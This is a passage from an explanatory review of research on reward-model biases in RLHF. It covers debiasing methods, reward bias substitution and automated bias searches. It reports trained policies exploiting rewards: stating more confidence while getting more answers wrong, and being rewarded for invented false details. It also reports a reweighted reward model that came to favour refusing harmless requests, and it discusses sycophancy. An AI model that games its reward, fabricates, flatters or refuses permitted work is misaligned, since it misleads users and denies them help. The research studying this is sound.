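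The effect on length was smaller. The scores of the ordinary reward model trained on Skywork data had a correlation of 0.533 with length on the benchmark RM-Bench, and the penalty reduced this to 0.468. That was the lowest value of any method compared, but most of the original correlation remained. The resulting policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

Formatting bias, by contrast, almost disappeared. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues had planted a preference for bold text and lists. The penalty cut both preferences from about 90 percent to just over 50, much as deleting the formatted pairs had done. But accuracy on hard chat questions rose by nearly nine points, to 80.1 percent, whereas deletion had lowered it. The figures for the ordinary model are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, so they may come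 from the earlier runs. If so, differences in the training setup could explain some of the gain in accuracy.

Each additional bias needs its own label, classifier and penalty, and the penalties can interfere with each other. At 40 percent contamination, the sycophancy penalty alone raised accuracy on pairs with the added phrase from 82.6 to 88.6 percent. Adding a length penalty lowered that accuracy to 84.4 percent. At 80 percent contamination, the penalties interfered little.

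### A proof, and what it assumes

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when it is possible in principle to separate the bias from everything else. They assume that hidden variables of two kinds generate each prompt and answer, T:

T = g(Z_C, Z_S)

Z_S depends on an observable stand-in for the bias, S, such as the answer's length, and Z_C is independent of S. The function g is invertible, so the text determines all the hidden variables. The main theorem also requires that changing S changes the probability of every event that involves Z_S, though S needs only two different values. Under these conditions, a model that fits the joint distribution of T and S, and keeps its own version of Z_C independent of S, recovers Z_C up to an invertible transformation, so its version contains all the information in Z_C and nothing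 more from Z_S.

The practical method has two stages. The first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a few variables and reconstructs the text from them, by minimising

loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(encoder's output, expected distribution given S) + λ · HSIC(Z_C, S)

The first term preserves the information in the text. The second makes the hidden variables follow a distribution in which only Z_S may vary with S. The third uses HSIC, a measure of dependence, to push Z_C to be independent of the bias. The second stage trains an ordinary reward model on the recovered Z_C alone.

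A second theorem uses several annotators instead of S and covers biases that nobody has named. If one annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and flattery, they share accuracy and clarity. By this theorem, the shared variables can be recovered if, among other conditions, each annotator's reward is a linear function of the hidden variables. The shared variables are exactly the legitimate qualities only if the annotators all care about every legitimate quality and have no bias in common. If they all like flattery, the method treats flattery as a legitimate quality.

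Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named bias. For sycophancy, they again planted "Yes, you are right." in the training data, then varied how often it appeared with the correct answer in the test data. The ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 0.47, slightly below the 0.49 of a model that gave random scores. A model trained with Wang and colleagues' invariance penalty reached 0.54, and one trained with the new method reached 0.63.

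All of these models used BERT, a small and old encoder. The new method's worst-case accuracy was within 0.05 of that of a model trained on clean data, which implies that the clean model reached only about 0.68. The experiment shows that the method reduced the accuracy lost to the planted phrase, but in a reward model that was poor at the task even when trained on clean data.

In a similar test with planted concepts, the ordinary model's worst-case accuracy was 0.31 and the new method's was 0.60. But a reward model trained on all the hidden variables, including the spurious ones, reached 0.55, so most of the gain in accuracy came from using the autoencoder's representation. Discarding the spurious variables had a larger effect on the bias itself, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

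### Naming the bias

A newer objective rewards relevance to the prompt instead of penalising particular biases. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer. With s as the reconstruction error, they minimise

loss = −log sigmoid[(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k · (s_chosen − s_rejected)]

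Without its second term, this loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. With it, the best-fitting reward is the ordinary reward minus k·s, so answers that reveal less about their prompt get lower scores. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. Safe refusals were a problem because they may reveal little about the request, so training ignores the second term when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a set threshold.

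Like RRM and the data augmentation in Srivastava and colleagues' Crome, this method needs no list of biases. But its theory assumes that the unwanted features are independent of the prompt. Agreement with a user's opinion depends on the prompt, and an answer that repeats the opinion may even make the prompt easier to reconstruct.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What someone has to supply | Biases in the tests | Reward model |
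|---|---|---|---|
| Separate length output | Length, which a program can count | Natural length bias | 7 billion parameters |
| Invariance penalty | The feature's value in each answer | Natural length and demographic biases, planted phrase and concepts | 8 billion |
| Information bottleneck | Nothing | Exploitation in general, planted phrase | 70 million to 8 billion |
| Penalty on shared information | A bias label for each pair | Natural length bias, planted phrase and formatting | 8 billion |
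| Recovered hidden variables | A stand-in for the bias, or annotators with different biases | Planted phrase and concepts | BERT |
| Prompt reconstruction | Nothing | Restyled answers | 2 and 9 billion |

Length is the easiest bias to label, and these studies tested it in its natural form more often than any other bias. Every test for sycophancy used the same fixed phrase. A text search can label that phrase, but labelling real sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was right. A reward model can also pass such a test on a fixed set of answers and still favour subtler agreement that a policy later learns to produce.

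### When the feature carries information about quality

Making a reward model's scores independent of a feature is the wrong goal if better answers really do have more of it. Suppose quality q and length f each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the reward is q + b·f. A model that ignores length has b = 0, and its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length. Reducing that correlation to zero requires b = −0.3, which gives the shorter of two equally good answers a higher score. The scores then have a correlation of 0.95 with quality. If quality and length instead have a correlation of 0.8, making the scores uncorrelated with length requires b = −0.8, and their correlation with quality falls to 0.6.

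Some of the 0.468 that remained in Li and colleagues' length experiment may therefore be justified. When they raised the penalty's weight λ from 1 to 10, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 47.9 to 64.4 percent, but accuracy on the easy part fell from 88.9 to 74.9 percent. They attribute the fall to the loss of simple cues that often suffice on easy questions. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped significantly, which they describe as over-correction.

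The theory of Ng and colleagues has the same limitation, because it defines a hidden variable as free of bias only if the variable is independent of S. If S is length and thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness belongs to Z_S, and the method discards it.

Wang and colleagues' conditional penalty is more permissive because it lets long answers score higher on average when annotators choose them more often. But it relies on the annotators' choices being right. A reward model that gave every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 would incur no penalty, even if the annotators had chosen every answer because it was flattering.

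## If a bias disappears from a test, has it gone?

A bias that disappears from a test may remain elsewhere, because a policy trained on the corrected reward can produce answers quite unlike those in the test, and the correction may affect them differently. In the clearest experiment so far, Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers during training. The policy gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also got more factual questions wrong and stated more confidence in its answers. They call this reward bias substitution, because the correction reduces one bias while the policy learns to exploit another.

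### Fixed answers and optimised answers

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. Users see different answers, which come from a policy trained on the corrected reward.

A bias that hardly matters in the fixed collection can appear in most of the policy's answers. Suppose one test answer in 1,000 contains an invented quotation, and the reward model adds 2.5 to the score of any such answer. Test accuracy barely changes, because few comparisons involve one. Suppose also that a policy starts out inventing quotations at the same rate, and its answers are otherwise equally good. By the formula for the best policy in the first section, with β = 0.25, it ends up doing so in 96 percent of its answers.

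Corrections have a similar weakness. Many length corrections estimate how strongly the score depends on length in the audit data and then subtract that dependence. A test on the same data will show little remaining dependence, because the correction was fitted to remove it there. The estimate may still be wrong for the answers the policy moves towards.

### A length penalty with a side effect

For the training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, as the policy. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five in the projection study, and they left it unchanged. They trained the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

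training reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four policies at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8), changing only the random seed among the four. Each run took 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The runs with λ = 0 are the control, with the same training but no penalty.

To test factual accuracy, they used 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. The policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers. They also gave the policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For sycophancy, they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The results were:

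| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence (right against wrong answers) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

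In the control, training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, which shows that the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions would by itself give a margin of error of only about 0.03, so the four runs must have differed a lot. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

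Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty removed hedging. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so leaving it out gains 0.72 points when λ = 8. This reward model also gives hedged answers lower scores, as Fein and colleagues found, so both parts of the training reward favour a confident tone. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals or measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence for the penalised policy's answers. Less hedging also doesn't obviously explain why the policy got more answers wrong, rather than just sounding surer of the same answers.

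The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. A similar penalty had a different side effect in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the only way the policy still exploited the reward was by refusing requests too cautiously. That study did not compare its refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

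A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, the models' verdicts on who was at fault, given in response to a separate query, had no reliable relation to the length of these answers. Sycophancy also did not change significantly in the training experiment, but that experiment measured whether the policy gave in to pushback, not whether it endorsed bad behaviour.

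### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality and at the change in the average of every unwanted feature that the correction did not target:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
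| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the run with λ = 8 as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy to measure true quality and treating stated confidence as the other unwanted feature. If confidence were not treated as unwanted, the same run would count as overcorrection.

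"Contaminated success" is the outcome developers are most likely to mistake for success, because the policy has improved overall. Its new bias may still matter later, for example if further training strengthens it.

Overcorrection has two possible causes, and a developer can tell them apart by applying only part of the correction. If subtracting, say, 40 percent of the estimated length effect produces a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction has removed something useful.

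The outcome can also depend on which answers a developer used to fit the correction. Suppose the score depends on length as f + f², where f is the length relative to an average answer. The score rises with length around f = 0 but falls with length around f = −1.5. In a simulation with this kind of reward, a straight-line correction fitted around f = 0 subtracted a slope of 1.00 and led to harmful substitution. A correction fitted around f = −1.5 subtracted a slope of −1.40, so it added a bonus for length, and it led to contaminated success.

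### Why a fixed test cannot tell them apart

The impossibility theorem covers any measurement on a fixed set of answers, including accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of these. Even if the tester also knows the true quality of each answer, there are four situations in which all the test results are identical but the same correction has different outcomes: success in the first, contaminated success in the second, harmful substitution in the third and overcorrection in the fourth.

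The proof keeps the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test answers the same and changes only the policy's starting point. Suppose each answer has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, all measured as numbers. The reward model adds the three together, while true quality is accuracy alone. The correction subtracts length from the score. If the starting policy's features follow a normal distribution, the best policy has an exact form, and the correction changes the average of any feature by

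change = −(covariance of the feature with length in the starting policy) / β

With β = 1 and features of variance 1, four starting policies give these outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
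| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers are the same in every row, so no score computed from them can distinguish the rows. The normal distribution makes the calculation exact, but the argument doesn't depend on it. (Formally, the proof cuts off extreme values so that rewards stay bounded.)

This example reverses the sign of one correlation in the original proof, where confidence falls by 0.5 in the middle two cases. Lamparth and colleagues still count that fall as redirection, because their definition includes any increase or decrease in another unwanted feature. A correction that lowered accuracy and also made the policy less overconfident would therefore count as bias substitution, even though no bias had grown.

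The theorem proves that a fixed test can mislead, but not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. This suggests that a benchmark is a useful but incomplete guide. A tester can also get around the theorem when the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known. Weighting each answer by exp(reward / β) then gives an estimate of how the trained policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

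Tests that measure only rankings also miss any change a correction makes to the spread of the scores, which affects the trained policy, as the first section explained.

A matching sufficiency theorem shows that a tester can always identify the outcome from the average true quality and the average of every unwanted feature in the answers of both trained policies. These averages define the outcomes, so the proof is short. A version for finite samples replaces "no change" with "no change beyond the margin of error". The result also covers policies trained with DPO.

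The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to supply the true quality and a complete list of unwanted features. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last condition often fails for text, since an answer of ten characters cannot contain 20 exclamation marks. A partly useful feature such as length will usually count as legitimate under the formal definition, so the scheme would not flag a policy that began to overuse it. The theorem compares averages, so it misses changes that cancel out, such as more flattery on political questions and less on medical ones.

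### Length corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length calibration by Huang and colleagues (2025), which subtracts the overall length trend from the scores. On AlpacaEval, it nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length pooled across prompts (from 0.316 to 0.037), but not the correlations within prompts.

Removing a correlation across all prompts can create one within individual prompts. Suppose a question about a date has answers of 10 and 110 words that both score 2, and a request for an essay has answers of 410 and 510 words that both score 6. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but the best straight line through all four points rises by 0.94 for every 100 words. Subtracting that line from the scores brings the overall correlation to zero, but the shorter answer to each prompt then scores 0.94 higher than the longer one.

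The retest used the same five reward models and the same best-of-64 selection as the projection study. The table gives the average correlation within prompts before and after calibration. The win rate has the same meaning as in that study, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
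| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

Among answers to the same prompt, calibration worked as intended only for DeBERTa, the oldest model. After calibration, the four newer models favoured shorter answers to chat prompts and longer answers to mathematics problems. One plausible reason for the difference is that harder problems get longer answers with lower scores, so subtracting the pooled trend adds a bonus for length.

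The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. On AlpacaEval, two reward models selected significantly worse answers and two selected significantly better ones. The largest loss on mathematics was 3.6 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

The calibration may still be useful despite these results. In the original study, it raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models, and policies trained with DPO on calibrated rewards had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher. The retest used a single setting without tuning it for each reward model. Lamparth and Fein also helped develop the projection method, which did better in the same comparison. However, that method also led AllenAI-Llama-8B to select worse answers to chat prompts.

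### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify success in their sense. The papers fall into these groups:

| Evidence | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 | Length balancing, length calibration, projection |
| Policy improved, but other unwanted features went largely unmeasured | 12 | ODIN, RRM, Crome, the invariance penalty |
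| No clear measurement of the correction's effect on a policy's quality | 13 | The linear sycophancy penalty, recovered hidden variables |

In the first group, *A Long Way to Go* (2024) balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data. On one dataset, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. On another dataset the correlation hardly changed, and the resulting policy won only 44 percent of comparisons with an ordinary one.

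A side effect can appear even before anyone trains a policy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), from the last group of papers, retrained a reward model after reweighting its preference pairs, and the model's accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the model came to favour refusing harmless requests.

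A method may still work even if its paper does not meet this standard. The standard requires evidence that no other unwanted feature has changed, which hardly any study tries to provide, and the twelve papers in the middle group do report better policies. The more practical finding is that none of the 30 papers measured the confidence of the policy's answers, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using starting policies from two different model families, and estimating quality with a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.

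### Suppressing a shortcut in an image classifier

Researchers had already seen the same pattern in image classifiers. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), classifiers trained with methods that suppressed one labelled shortcut relied more on a second, unlabelled one than classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy on images with neither shortcut moved closer to normal, so a test on those images alone would have suggested that the classifier had become more robust.

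The saturation effect from the second section is one explanation. Suppose two shortcuts usually occur together and each adds 1.5 to the score for the correct category. The total of 3 leaves an error of 0.05, so neither weight changes much. If a debiasing method removes one shortcut, the score falls to 1.5 and the error rises to 0.18, so training pushes almost four times as hard to strengthen the other shortcut. Balancing the data for the first shortcut does not prevent this if the second still predicts the label.

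Retraining the classifier shifts its reliance from one feature to another. In the length-penalty experiment, the reward model never changed, and the shift happened in the policy. A developer who retrains a reward model and then trains a policy on it could face both problems.

### Searching for unknown biases

Most tests measure biases that someone already suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to look for others. They need only the reward model's scores, not its weights. The search works as follows:

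1. For each of 20 topics, a language model writes a varied set of user prompts. Several other models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests traits that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it is less likely to repeat well-known examples.
3. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each trait while changing as little else as possible. The researchers record the average change in the reward and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the trait.
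4. The search keeps traits that the reward model likes and the judge dislikes, asks for variations on them, and repeats the test.

The surviving traits then go through a check with three rewriting models, a manual review and a final test on new prompts. Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. It ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 held up statistically in the final test.

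The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words, which came up in questions about the assistant's political opinions. One sampled answer happened to contain a typing error, and the search developed the idea over several rounds:

| Round | Trait | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
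| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two traits lowered the reward model's scores, so a search that tested only the initial suggestions would have missed the bias. In a small comparison with the same total number of suggestions, five rounds of refinement seemed to work better than a single round, but the researchers ran each version only once.

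A more worrying bias appeared in questions about events that never happened. The search suggested that responses scored higher when they included short quotations attributed to a named official, so the researchers wrote a broader test by hand, in which the rewriting model added specific false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, though the judge preferred the invented version in only 16 percent of pairs. A policy trained on this reward model would be rewarded for making things up.

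Some preferences were limited to certain topics. Across a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured bold text but had no clear preference for lists. On requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. A test that averages over all prompts can miss such a bias.

The search can miss biases too. Wang and colleagues planted known biases and checked whether the first round of suggestions included them. It often did, even when the bias was weak compared with other influences on the reward. But it did much worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the trait, and it could not suggest a trait that never appeared. The search also discards any bias that the chosen judge shares. This could easily hide sycophancy, since chatbots acting as judges favoured the flattering answer in most of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

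A bias in the reward model may also never reach the policy. If a policy uses triple spaces once in a million answers, a short training run will almost certainly never sample one, so it will have nothing to reinforce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and did not train a policy. Their results are therefore a list of features to measure in a policy's answers, which is also how Lamparth and colleagues suggest using them.

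### What a list of features leaves out

Two policies can have the same average on every measured feature, however many there are, and still differ on an unmeasured one. In the length-penalty experiment, a team that tracked only length, MMLU accuracy and sycophancy would have found shorter answers, steady accuracy and no significant change in sycophancy, and could reasonably have reported a success. The automated search would not have led the team to check confidence, because it did not find a confidence bias in that reward model. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can at most claim that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

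A longer list also produces more false alarms. If a correction leaves 20 independent features unchanged and a developer tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is 64 percent. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but make small real changes easier to miss. A developer can avoid this trade-off by using one set of answers to find possible changes and a fresh set to confirm them, but this still covers only the features on the list.
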